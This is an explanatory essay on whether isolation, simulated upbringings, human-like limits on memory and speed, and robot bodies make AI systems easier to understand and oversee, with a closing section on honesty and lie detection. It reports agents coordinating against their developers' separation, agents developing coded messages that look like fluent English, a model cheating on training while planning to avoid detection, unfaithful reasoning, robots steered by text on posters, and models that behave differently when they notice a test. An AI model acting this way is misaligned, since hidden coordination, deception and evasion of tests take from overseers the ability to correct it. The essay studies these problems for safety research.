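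Anthropic's dreaming process leaves the old notes untouched, so a developer can compare them with the new ones and discard the new ones if necessary. Developers can also let the memory update automatically, but then they may not notice a change until the agent acts on it. If a system reorganises itself overnight, it would be safer to ask it the same questions before and after, including what it counts as urgent and which requests it would refuse, and to keep it out of use until someone has compared the answers.

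## What does disconnecting an AI from networks achieve?

A disconnected AI system keeps working, unlike a paused one, but it can affect only what it can reach without a network. Developers isolate AI systems mainly to limit the harm the systems can do, and this works as long as the systems stay isolated. Isolation's effect on how well people understand a system depends on whether the system loses contact with the internet, other AI systems, or facts about the outside world.

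### The internet, other AI systems and the outside world

Without an internet connection, an AI that prepares tax returns for a small accountancy firm can't file them, and someone has to load this year's tax rates onto its computer. Disconnection also makes the AI slightly easier to understand. If it calls a client's new van "deductible", the accountant can search the same stored documents the AI had for the rule. With internet access, the AI might have relied on a page that has since changed.

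If the firm also keeps the AI away from other AI systems, it can't pass half the returns to another copy or adopt another system's conclusions. The accountant then has only one system's work to examine when something goes wrong, and there is no risk of two systems developing a shorthand she can't follow. But she also can't ask a second AI to try to explain the first one's more obscure notes.

Withholding knowledge of the outside world is much more drastic. An AI that had never read about governments or businesses could add up a column of figures but wouldn't know what a tax was. It could form fewer harmful plans, but the accountant would have trouble explaining to it why a client was upset about a penalty.

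### OpenAI's practice in 2026

OpenAI uses the first kind of isolation without the last. It paused training of its most advanced models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 and now trains them without live internet access, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. During the pause, OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). The models now use a stored version of the web instead (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026), so they can still learn a great deal about the world.

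Separating AI systems from one another can be difficult. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated and coordinated, as the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI went offline for safety and security, and any effect on intelligibility is a by-product. A stored web might help intelligibility a little, as the accountant's stored documents do, but it might also leave gaps in what a model learns. A stored copy of a shop's website can show a "place order" button, but clicking it doesn't charge anyone or send a parcel. Unless developers simulated those consequences, a model that practised only on stored pages might learn to treat placing an order as only a click, and users could later connect it to real shops.

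### Copying weights and using words

Isolation from others of its kind makes more difference to a machine than to a person, because machines can share what they learn without putting it into words. Suppose two copies of a network start out identical, and one trains on medical papers while the other trains on law reports. One weight is 0.50 in both. The medical papers push it up by 0.08, and the law reports push it down by 0.04. The copies can average these changes and both set the weight to 0.52. If they do this often enough for every weight, each copy benefits from both sets of text despite processing only one.

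A doctor and a lawyer can't do this, because the connections in one brain don't match those in the other. They have to talk, which is slow. A small language model with a billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 billion bits. A fast network link, at 10 billion bits a second, can send them in under two seconds. If speech conveys about 40 bits a second, saying the same amount aloud would take more than twelve years without a break.

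Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, traces the difference to hardware. Any suitable digital computer can run a network's weights, so the knowledge in them can outlive every device that has held it and is in that sense immortal. In 2022 Hinton described an alternative he called mortal computation. Each device would learn to exploit its own physical quirks, such as small differences between its components. Its weights would be useless in any other device, so what it had learned would be lost when it broke.

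A mortal computer could pass on its knowledge only by teaching. It would show its answers to another device, which would adjust itself until it gave similar ones, a method known as distillation. Hinton proposed mortal computation to save energy, not to make AI intelligible, but a useful side effect of teaching is that other people can observe it. A student at the back of the room can follow a surgeon explaining an incision to a trainee. By contrast, engineers can record every number when two copies of a model average their weights and still not know what either copy learned.

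The student can follow the surgeon because they share a language. Distillation usually passes on probabilities for many possible answers. A program that identifies animals might give 90% wolf, 9% dog and 1% fox, which anyone can read. But a language model produces a new list for every word fragment it writes, and each list covers tens of thousands of possible fragments. Mortal hardware would therefore slow down the exchange between machines without necessarily making it readable.

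Developers can get much of the benefit with ordinary computers by letting copies of an AI exchange only text. People can then read everything the copies send each other, but this helps only if the words keep their usual meanings.

### Agents that drift away from human language

Words may lose their usual meanings if training rewards agents only for results. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to divide up books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each agent. The agents first learned from negotiations between people, then practised against each other for points. When both agents kept learning during practice, their messages diverged from human language. To prevent this, the researchers let only one agent keep learning, while its partner stayed as it was after training on the human negotiations. They also alternated practice with more training on those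 negotiations.

Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela (2019) found language drift between two fully cooperative agents. One agent translated French into English, and the other translated that English into German. After both had learned from human translations, the researchers rewarded the pair only for the quality of the German. The German improved but the English got worse, because the second agent could learn to decode whatever the first one wrote.

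One remedy is to reward agents for sounding human as well as for succeeding:

score = task reward + β × log p(message)

Here p(message) is the probability that a model of human writing gives to the message, and β sets how much weight that probability gets. Suppose an agent in the negotiation game wants two hats and can choose from three messages.

| Message | Task reward | log p | Score if β = 0 | Score if β = 0.1 |
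|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like both hats" | 6 | −10 | 6 | 5 |
| "hats to me to me to me" | 7 | −40 | 7 | 3 |
| "I'd like both books", as a code for hats | 7 | −10 | 7 | 6 |

With β at zero, the agent has no reason to prefer normal English. Raising β to 0.1 makes the garbled message the worst choice, but the best choice is now a fluent sentence that means something other than what it says. A person reading the messages would be worse off, because she would notice garbled text but not the code.

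Lee, Cho and Kiela therefore added pictures. Each French sentence described a photograph, and they also rewarded the first agent when its English matched the right photograph. Combining this with a reward for fluency worked best. Yuchen Lu and colleagues (2020) reduced drift with a method inspired by how languages pass from one generation to the next. They copied an agent, let the copy practise the task, and trained the original to imitate a sample of the copy's messages. Then they repeated the cycle.

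These agents were far simpler than present language models, and they drifted because training kept changing their weights. Two finished models that email each other about invoices are less likely to drift in this way because they are not being retrained while they do so. The risk is greater when developers train several models together. Keeping AI systems apart would prevent this drift, but training them on human conversations and captioned photographs might also prevent it, by keeping their language closer to the way people talk.

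### Growing up in a simulated world

Agents in Cannell's simulated world are cut off from our world but can interact with each other. Hidden human judges watch them for signs of altruism. Almost no information flows back from the judges to the agents, so the agents can't learn to please them.

In the tests described in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, designers would steer agents into situations where their interests conflicted with those of others. Panels of randomly chosen people would score the agents' choices, and simpler AI programs would learn to predict the scores so that testing could expand. In the final test, the most successful agent would gain enormous magical power. It could then give up its own life to revive all the other agents and permanently empower them, or keep power for itself at their expense. The operators could also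 copy the losing agents out of the simulation and ask which winner's world they would rather live in.

The plan assumes that advanced AI will work much like the brain. Cannell argues that researchers are in effect reverse engineering the brain, and that capable systems will end up with similar designs and basic drives. In 2022 he doubted that transformers, the network design behind language models, would scale to AGI in their existing form. He expected that letting a model write down its thoughts and read them back would probably help, but not enough. Models that reason this way have since become far more capable than he seems to have expected. They also learned about computers, simulations and AI from human writing, so it is too late to raise them in a world without those things.

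Even for a new system, Cannell's view of learning weakens the test. He thinks training data will be the main difference between advanced minds, yet he wants to test a design on the knowledge of a pre-technological world and then retrain it on the knowledge of ours. Like identical twins raised in a medieval village and present-day Seoul, the two trained systems would share a design but might behave differently. Good behaviour in the first is some evidence about the second, but hardly enough to justify giving the second great power.

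Training on far more data, about a different world, could easily upset the mechanism Cannell is testing, which makes an agent adopt other agents' interests as its own. He could reply that a good mechanism should survive a change in training, but by his own account this one depends on timing. His agents start out seeking power for themselves and gradually become altruistic. If they become altruistic too early, they may not learn enough about others, and if they do so too late, they may become powerful while still selfish.

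### Would the agents suspect?

Cannell thinks the agents won't realise they are in a simulation, however clever they are, because nothing in their world would give them the concepts. He remarks that a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become a Plato. That example is awkward because Plato imagined the prisoners in the cave. Cannell grants that Plato anticipated the idea of a simulated world, but only vaguely.

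An agent's suspicion that someone is watching and will reward good behaviour may be enough to spoil the test. People in many societies have believed this without knowing about computers. Cannell considers religion a bigger problem than escape, and wants designers to write belief systems in which no god judges how agents treat each other.

A later forum post, *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, makes a shorter case for the same approach and includes a draft scripture in which an indifferent creator checks on the world every 500 years or so and rules out any afterlife. The post also mentions several clues an agent might notice. Characters controlled by people would respond only some of the time and seem extremely slow, and the world would have bugs that needed explaining.

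The text the agents read could also reveal that their world is simulated. The post calls for a large body of text set entirely inside the simulated world, with three people checking each piece for slips. Suppose it contained 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the figure Cannell gives for GPT-3's training. At his rate of 300 tokens a minute, one person reading 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 14,000 years, so three readers for each text would need about 42,000 years of work in total. Better learning methods might need less text, as the post suggests, but the checkers could still miss a careless mention of a screen.

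### Would good behaviour carry over?

The post's case for releasing an agent rests on what its writer calls an intuition: an agent that does what people want in all of a million very different tests will probably also do so after release.

Statistics partly supports this. If an agent fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million tests, this drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in a million. A perfect record would therefore be strong evidence that failures are rare in situations like those tested. But no test could include programming, the internet, or the discovery that the agent's whole life had been a test. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* lists this kind of gap among seven ways the plan could fail. Another is that a released AI might want revenge for earlier AIs that its makers had shut down.

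The judges would also have trouble knowing what the agents meant. If an agent says it would give its life for everyone, "everyone" means the inhabitants of its own world. The judges need to know whether the agent would include people outside the simulation, but they can't ask without revealing that such people exist.

### Removing AI from the training data

A less drastic measure would keep text about the real world in the training data and remove only what people have written about AI. The model could still learn about taxes, weather and grief, but it would find it harder to recognise a test designed for an AI, and it wouldn't have read any stories in which an AI deceives its makers. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* includes this measure in a much broader ban, which also covers computers and nearly everything else about our world.

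Removing only passages about AI would preserve far more of the vocabulary people share with a model, but it would also hide less. A history of chess mentions the program that beat the world champion, and the champion's obituary might too. Even if developers caught every such passage, a model that knew what computers were could probably imagine one that talks. Removing passages about computers too would mean losing much of what people have written in the last fifty years.

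A model that had never encountered the concept of AI might also mislead people about itself. Nearly everything it had read in the first person would be by a human. If asked where it grew up, it might name a town, because in its training data anyone who can answer a question grew up somewhere. Developers could explain what it was before releasing it, but they would then be teaching it the concept they had removed. Removing the concept could still be worthwhile if they had finished their tests by then, though they would have tested a model with a quite different concept of itself.

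### Learning what people mean

Any AI that talks to people has to learn how they use words, and reading can teach it only part of this. Steels and Belpaeme's simulated agents had identical eyes but still divided up colours differently unless they talked to each other. An AI could make similar mistakes with a word like "rude". If it applies the word to everyone who writes short emails, someone has to notice the mistake and point it out, because a book can't.

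This kind of teaching doesn't require the internet. A developer could put a system on a disconnected computer and have people from many backgrounds talk to it every day. The developer would also have to keep the system up to date, because people keep changing how they use words. But every conversation gives the system some influence over a person who can leave the room and act on what it said, so the system becomes less isolated as more people teach it.

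The teachers in a simulated world would have to pretend to live in it. Cannell accepts that some human participation might be necessary to get the first agents started. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* proposes that trained people control some of the characters and talk to the AI in text. They couldn't mention their real jobs, families or homes. The post also proposes that some of them insult and lie to the agents, to check that the agents stay aligned when people treat them badly. An agent might then learn the word "honest" from people who were deceiving it about almost everything, and the judges would have to work out what it meant when it called itself honest.

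## Can these limits be built into real AI systems, and what would they cost?

Anyone building these limits into an AI system today would probably start with an already trained language model. During training, the model would already have learned about hospitals, infrared cameras and other AI systems. Giving it a body with two eyes and two hands, or disconnecting it from the network, would not remove that knowledge.

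### Limits added after training

A sighted woman who puts on a blindfold still remembers what things look like, unlike someone born blind. Similarly, a model that loses a sensor after training keeps what it learned from that sensor. It has also been trained on far more text than any person could read. GPT-3's training text would take one reader thousands of years, and GPT-3 is small by current standards.

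Developers could train a model to stop using some of what it knows, but Minai is sceptical of late corrections. He compares teaching a model to behave after its main training to civilising an adult raised by wolves, and thinks the model is the harder case because it already knows so much. He expects old tendencies to resurface. He is writing about values, but suppressing knowledge raises a similar problem. A model trained never to mention infrared might still rely on what it knows about it, and its explanations would then leave out part of the real reason for its answers. Minai would rather teach values in stages from the start, before a model's choices become complicated, which would mean building a new system.

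In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI safety company Conjecture, concluded that nobody can know everything a trained model already contains. They wanted to know exactly what a model had learned from each thing they taught it, so they imagined an "Empty Language Model" that would first learn patterns without facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time and check how the model interpreted each one.

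This would come closer than any later restriction to giving an AI a limited history. But facts and patterns are hard to separate, since a model can learn some grammar and some physics from a sentence such as "the ice melted in the sun". Leahy and Alfour said a true empty model was too expensive for them, and worked on training existing models further instead.

### One body, many copies

A robot's body limits where the robot can act, but the weights that control it can run in any number of other bodies. In February 2025 the robotics company Figure showed two humanoid robots with identical weights putting away groceries together.

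Suppose a company runs one model in a thousand care-home robots and retrains it every month on recordings from all of them. A robot looks at a resident's arm and says, "I've seen this rash before." A nurse would naturally assume it had seen the rash in that building, but the recording may have come from another city. The robot has a human-like body, but its "I" doesn't refer to one body's experience as a person's does.

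Copying can also help people understand robots. Once the nurse has learned how one robot uses the word "unsteady", she can expect the other 999 to use it the same way, at least until the next update. She can't assume that about her human colleagues. If the company gave each robot a separate history to make it more like a person, she would have to get to know each one.

Today's robots depend heavily on shared data. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson give the example of π0.5, a model that can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. In the data behind this ability, 97.6% of the examples were material such as recordings from different robots, web images and labels written by people. Most of what a robot running π0.5 has learned therefore comes from other robots and the web.

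Dependence on remote computers is easier to remove. The robot Misty relied on an external computer for conversation, but a robot that has to catch a falling cup can't wait for a distant server. For this reason, Alt and colleagues expect some part of any robot's AI to run in fast control loops. Figure's two robots did their computing on board, and in June 2025 Google DeepMind released a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs on the robot without a network. Developers can therefore disconnect some robots, but a disconnected robot keeps what it learned from the others.

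Anyone who has the model's weights could also run it on a server, without a body. The limits therefore apply only to the robot, unless the weights work on just one device, as in Hinton's mortal computers.

### How limited is a person?

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) and their shorter *Artificial Stupidity* (2020) give the most specific recommendations for limiting memory and speed. "Artificial stupidity" means deliberately limiting a machine so that it performs a task no better than a human. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want an AI with general intelligence but no more ability than an average person.

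| | Estimate for people | Recommendation for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits | About 10⁷ bits; more than 10 Gb is "unsafe" |
| Working memory | 7 ± 2 items | Two or three pointers to stored items |
| Seeing a complex image | Up to 100 milliseconds | A delay that depends on the image |
| Making a choice | Longer when there is more uncertainty | The same rule |
| Operations per second | At most about 10¹⁷ | No more than a person, plus limits on the methods used |

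The low figure for storage comes from Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that 10⁷ bits might be enough for a machine to pass as human in a written conversation. The upper limit is based on the size of English Wikipedia's text, about 12 Gb when compressed, because Trazzi and Yampolskiy didn't want an AI to have an encyclopedia permanently in memory.

The proposal doesn't clearly distinguish gigabits from gigabytes, but either limit would rule out the leading language models. At 16 bits per weight, ten gigabits holds 625 million weights and ten gigabytes holds 5 billion, while many current models have hundreds of billions of weights.

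The limit on operations has the opposite problem, because it would let a language model write far faster than a person speaks. A typical model needs about two operations per weight to produce one token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, it could in principle write 500,000 tokens a second. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also mention an estimate for the brain of 10¹⁴ operations a second, which would still allow 500 tokens a second, while a person speaks about three words. They recognise that counting operations isn't enough, because evolution may not have given the brain the most efficient methods.

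The estimates vary so much partly because nobody knows exactly how the brain stores information. Trazzi and Yampolskiy write that standardised data on human limits doesn't exist for many tasks, and ask researchers to collect it. But better data wouldn't settle which human to copy, because a doctor with a notebook can keep track of far more than nine facts, and an expert can treat as one item what a beginner has to remember as several. An AI could hold a thousand facts in memory and still give a surgeon an explanation with four steps, so to make an AI easier to follow, developers would need to consider the listener's limits.

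Delays show how the same limit can inform people or mislead them. According to Hick's law, the time people take to choose increases with the uncertainty of the choice:

T = a + bH

Here a is a fixed reaction time, b is the extra time per bit, and H is the uncertainty in bits, which is log₂ n for n equally likely options. Choosing between two equally likely drugs involves 1 bit and choosing among eight involves 3, so the part of the delay that depends on uncertainty is three times as long with eight drugs. If a pharmacy robot paused for longer when its choice was more uncertain, the pharmacist could learn to double-check after a long pause. But she might double-check the wrong prescriptions if the length of the pause were set by the number of drugs on the shelf.

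Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe a 2018 demonstration in which Google's phone assistant said "uh" while making an appointment. The assistant said it to sound natural, whereas a person often says it while searching for a word. They also describe video games in which enemies move before they shoot, to give the player time to realise a fight has started. Slowing a machine only when a person needs to understand it, as these games do, may be more useful than slowing it all the time.

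In their 2018 paper, Trazzi and Yampolskiy also recommend giving AI human biases. An AI that overestimated how many people were watching might behave well when nobody was. One that underestimated how long its plans would take might fail to plan a takeover, but it would also be bad at scheduling operations. They advise caution with such biases, and concede that general intelligence may be impossible under limits as heavy as the ones they propose.

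### Conjecture's attempt at human-like reasoning

In February 2023, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* proposed building AI systems that copy the steps of human thought without copying the brain's physical workings. Conjecture wanted systems that were "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", which slowing down a chess program wouldn't achieve. Developers would combine simple parts, keep track of any computation they didn't understand, and use as little of it as possible. The system would have roughly human abilities and fail in human ways. A test would be whether it could replace a person in an organisation without much change in how the organisation behaved.

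In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Conjecture promised systems that would show their work in language people could read and edit. This proposal aims more directly at making systems understandable than limits on memory or speed do. The company ruled out autonomous agents, unlimited scaling and large models that nobody could inspect, and accepted that its systems would be less powerful than superintelligence.

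Readers of the first post questioned how such systems would compete. One asked whether Conjecture was counting on lawmakers to ban the alternatives, and another thought the company had started years too late. A third said that in the human genome project, a rival with a different technology started about seven years late and finished at about the same time. Conjecture had conceded that its path to AGI would be slower. It compared the two approaches to Deep Blue, a chess program that needed a lot of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, a later and much stronger program that learned by playing against itself.

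A system built from readable parts may not stay readable. Leahy and Alfour describe Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played the game Minecraft by writing small programs and reusing them. Some had sensible names such as "craftChest", but another was called "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A person could read any one of these programs and still lose track of how hundreds of them worked together.

By December 2024, Cognitive Emulation was the last of five phases in Conjecture's plan, after a platform for software developers, a new programming language and two stages of scaling up. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence. Companies close for many reasons, so the ending is weak evidence about whether the idea could work. But nobody has shown that an AI built in this way could replace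 a person as Conjecture hoped.

### Minai's conflict between safety and usefulness

Minai thinks safety and usefulness conflict for reasons more fundamental than money. He lists attributes that would make an agent safe, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, and 13 that would make it useful, including autonomy, creativity, broad perception and lifelong learning. Since no instruction covers every case, a useful agent has to choose its own intermediate goals and methods. The abilities that let it do this also let it deceive and disobey, and continued learning may weaken any good behaviour it started with.

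Minai thinks even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all 13 useful attributes. That seems too strong, because one of them is the ability to do things that humans can't, and human waiters do the job without it. A robot that only carries trays probably wouldn't need much imagination either. But he is right that some limits remove what people want from a machine.

Suppose a hospital wants its AI to use only what a radiologist can see. A CT scanner measures how strongly each part of the body absorbs X-rays, on a scale with thousands of levels. People can't distinguish that many shades of grey, so radiologists look at one part of the scale at a time. An AI can use all of it at once. The hospital could reduce each scan to shades people can tell apart before giving it to the AI, but the AI would then miss any tumour that showed up only in the discarded detail.

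Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a tumour.

| | Full scans | Reduced scans |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours the AI finds | 45 | 40 |
| False alarms | 60 | 60 |
| False alarms that doctors can rule out by looking | 0 | 40 |
| Patients who need a biopsy | 105 | 60 |

The limit spares 40 healthy people a biopsy, but the AI misses five more tumours. Many patients would reject that exchange. The hospital could instead run the AI both with and without the limit, and order a different kind of test when only the version with full scans raised an alarm. Doctors would then know which alarms they could check by eye, without losing information that might save someone.

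Reducing the scans might not make the AI's reasons visible anyway. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could usually tell a patient's sex from an ordinary colour photograph of the retina. Eye doctors can't do this from the same photograph because they don't see the pattern the network found in it.

### Hazards and costs of robots

People usually have time to ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but a robot that drops a patient can injure them immediately. Alt and colleagues also worry about less direct harm that involves no collision, such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler. Safety standards for robots mostly aim to prevent dangerous impacts, and most jobs that involve contact currently require fences or similar equipment. A fence would prevent even a robot with humanlike arms from helping someone out of bed.

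Human-like sight creates another risk because a robot might obey a sign telling it to ignore its instructions, even though a person might dismiss the same sign. In trials with real robots, researchers have used text on posters and bags to get around language-based safety mechanisms, and the attacks worked in different lighting and from different angles.

Testing is slow too. A million ten-minute tests would take one robot 19 years, or a hundred robots about ten weeks, not counting the time to reset each test. Researchers can't ethically stage many of the most dangerous situations with real people. They can simulate these situations, but Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to notice when a scene looks simulated. If a model behaves differently when it notices, the tests may not show how it will act in real situations.

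Bodies also make mistakes harder to undo. A company can replace a faulty model on its own servers in minutes. Replacing it in 10,000 disconnected home robots would take 25 working days if the company had 50 technicians who could each visit eight homes a day. A network connection would avoid this delay but would expose the robots to attackers and raise privacy concerns. So isolation, which is supposed to make an AI easier to control, can make a fleet of robots harder to correct. Switching a robot off can also be dangerous if it is supporting someone's weight.

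Another problem is that a robot with hands good enough to repair a dishwasher might be able to remove its own safety devices, which a chatbot can't do.

### Competitors and inspectors

A developer that accepts these limits has to compete with developers that don't. If one company limits its assistant's memory to a few items and a rival's assistant remembers a whole legal case, a law firm will probably buy the rival's. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat competition as a separate route to catastrophe, because it can lead to unsafe deployment decisions even if no AI has harmful goals.

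Powerful customers may also demand that a company remove its limits. Platformer reported that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to agree to "all lawful use" of its Claude models. If it refused, the Pentagon might invoke a Korean War–era law designed to compel factories to meet government needs. Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to S&P Global (2026), commentators pointed to a sudden rise in interest in Claude.

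So a limit can sometimes attract customers. But Anthropic's limits applied to only a few uses and didn't affect someone who asked Claude for help with a spreadsheet, whereas a human-like memory would. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access may be a better guide to which restrictions companies will accept, because it protected the company from its own models and still let customers connect the finished models to the internet.

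If every developer had to accept the same limit, none would fall behind the others because of it, but outsiders would need a way to check compliance. An inspector can count a robot's cameras, open its case to look for a radio, and measure its storage, but she can't see how many copies of the weights are running elsewhere or what text the developer trained them on.

Slow or wrong answers in a test don't prove that a system is limited. Turing pointed out that a machine could hide its skill at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes. Users of current models have a similar problem. *“Trust Us” Is Not a Control Surface* quotes Anthropic's documentation for its model Fable 5, which describes safeguards that make the model less effective on requests resembling advanced AI development. Users can't see when these safeguards apply, though Anthropic estimates that they affect about 0.03% of traffic.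 Hidden limits like these make a system harder to interpret, because a user who gets a poor answer to such a request can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the developer held it back.

Inspectors would therefore need access to the machines and their records. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose an interface that shows which processes are running, when, and how much computing power each uses, with logs that the AI can't erase. A regulator could also keep a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Inspectors could use it to check that a robot was running the approved model. The company could still run the same model without limits in a data centre, so inspectors would have to check the data centres too.

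Minai also raises the possibility that developers might agree on a limited number of well-understood designs, comparable to animal species. Inspectors and everyone else would then have fewer kinds of system to learn about. Experience with one system could help people predict the behavior of others of the same design, just as people can usually tell when a dog is about to bite partly because they have met other dogs.

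### Limits only in sensitive roles

Developers could avoid some of these drawbacks by limiting only the systems that do sensitive work, such as moving frail patients or helping a judge decide on bail. A hospital could write the limits into its contracts, so that every supplier faced the same conditions, and could have its staff inspect the machines. Minai says that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are easier to regulate than AGI partly because their uses are narrow. Rules for a particular job would also cover a narrow range of uses.

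The role would also help decide which limits are worth having. A robot that lifts patients needs cameras and touch sensors, but probably not email or a microphone that can hear through walls. Removing those would barely affect its work and would help a nurse know what the robot was responding to. The AI that reads scans needs every detail the scanner can give it, so limiting its sight could kill people.

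Staff might still get around the rules. A judge's clerk who found the approved system slow could paste the same case into an ordinary chatbot and give the judge its answer. The judge would then be relying on a system without these limits, even though the court's own system had passed every inspection.

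## Does an AI that people can understand also tell them the truth?

A judge whose court has approved an AI system still has to decide whether to believe it. The system might report that a defendant is "low risk" because he has a steady job. It may use "low risk" to mean that he will probably turn up for his trial, while the judge takes it to mean that he won't hurt anyone. It may actually have based the score on his postcode. Or it may be hiding evidence that he is dangerous.

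A person can rely on what an AI tells her only if its words mean what she thinks they mean, it gives its reasons accurately, and it doesn't intend to deceive her. Intelligibility covers the first two conditions but not the third, because a liar can speak clearly.

### How each condition can fail

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that had learned to use the label "wolf" for snow. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues built it in 2016, deliberately training it on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Experience with a body might have helped, because a robot that had spent time around dogs in all weathers would probably not have made this mistake, though some photographs of wolves on grass would have helped too. Limiting the classifier to what humans can see would have changed nothing, because it already worked from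 ordinary photographs.

A system can also use words normally, so that anyone can understand its reasoning, and still give the wrong reasons for its answer. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only a quarter of the time on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

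People can give inaccurate reasons for their own choices even though they have human bodies. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none of the shoppers mentioned the pair's position.

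Deception is different again, because the false impression serves a goal that the system has. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into text indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. Human-like senses wouldn't remove such a goal, and they might make it easier to achieve, since a lie works only if the listener understands the words as the liar expects.

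### How well do people detect lies?

People have the same kind of body and are still poor at detecting each other's lies, so a shared form of body does not make deceit easy to spot. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

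In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) concluded that people struggle to detect lies mainly because liars behave much like people telling the truth. Looking for the wrong signs seems to be a smaller problem. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, but Hartwig and Bond found that the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive largely matches the behaviour that accompanies actual lies. Bond and DePaulo also found that people judge lies they can hear more accurately than lies they can only see. A human-like face and hands would therefore be a poor guide to a robot's honesty, even if the robot somehow acquired our habits of lying too.

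Some researchers think a few people are much better than average at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman found that a minority of psychotherapists were very good at spotting lies about feelings, and that insightful police officers were good at spotting lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree. Many tests ask for only a few judgments, so a lucky guesser can look like an expert. Bond and DePaulo devised a statistical method to correct for this.

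A more recent criticism is that half the statements in these experiments are usually lies, while lies are much rarer in most conversations. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the effect of this difference by reanalysing Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. Here is what would happen with 1,000 statements if 100 were lies and listeners judged both lies and truths as accurately as they did in the experiments.

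| | Listener believes it | Listener thinks it's a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 53 | 47 |
| 900 truths | 549 | 351 |

The listener is now right about 60% of the time, although she is no better at telling lies from truths. She would be right 90% of the time if she believed everything. When she suspects a lie, there is only about a 12% chance that she has heard one, up from 10% before she listened. So the 54% figure doesn't describe accuracy in ordinary life, but the correction gives no reason to think people can tell when others are lying.

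### Is human deceit at least familiar?

An advocate of shared limits can reply that we know why people lie. They lie to get money, avoid punishment or spare someone's feelings. Insurers therefore ask for receipts, and judges can't try their own relatives. If a machine lied for a reason no person has had, we might not know which of its statements to check.

This is a fair point about where to look, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether a particular statement is false, since the lies in Bond and DePaulo's data were all told by humans. An AI also doesn't need a body to have a familiar motive. Teachers would recognise a student who cheats and then worries about getting caught, and Claude Mythos Preview did something similar without a body.

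Giving a robot humanlike needs could also give it new reasons to lie. A robot that needed to recharge might exaggerate a fault to get more time on its dock. A nurse working with it could guess its motive, but she would be better off with a robot that had nothing to gain from lying.

### Teaching shared concepts directly

Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts, a goal they call concept alignment, before they can agree on values. A young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into two glasses will believe that the tall, thin glass holds more than the short, wide one. She and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about who has more. Rane and colleagues think similar mismatches with AI could be catastrophic. They cite a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, and they attribute the death to the car having no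 concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

Fluent use of a word isn't enough to show that two speakers share a concept. Rane and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and all three meanings fit everything the linguist can observe.

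Rane and colleagues suggest narrowing the possibilities by starting with a language model and connecting its words to other kinds of experience. Their example is PaLM-E, a 2023 model for controlling robots, whose developers added camera images and other sensor data to a model that had already learned from text. Psychologists would find out what people normally know about, say, apples, including how they look, what biting one is like and that some are green. Developers would test the AI against that standard, and people would keep correcting it in conversation, much as they correct each other. Rane and colleagues say that training on human ratings, the usual method, changes a model's behaviour without showing whether its concepts have changed.

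Rane and colleagues want concept alignment to extend to smell, touch and balance, which partly supports the case for giving AI human-like senses. But the AI would not have to lose any senses to gain these, so a robot could keep its infrared camera.

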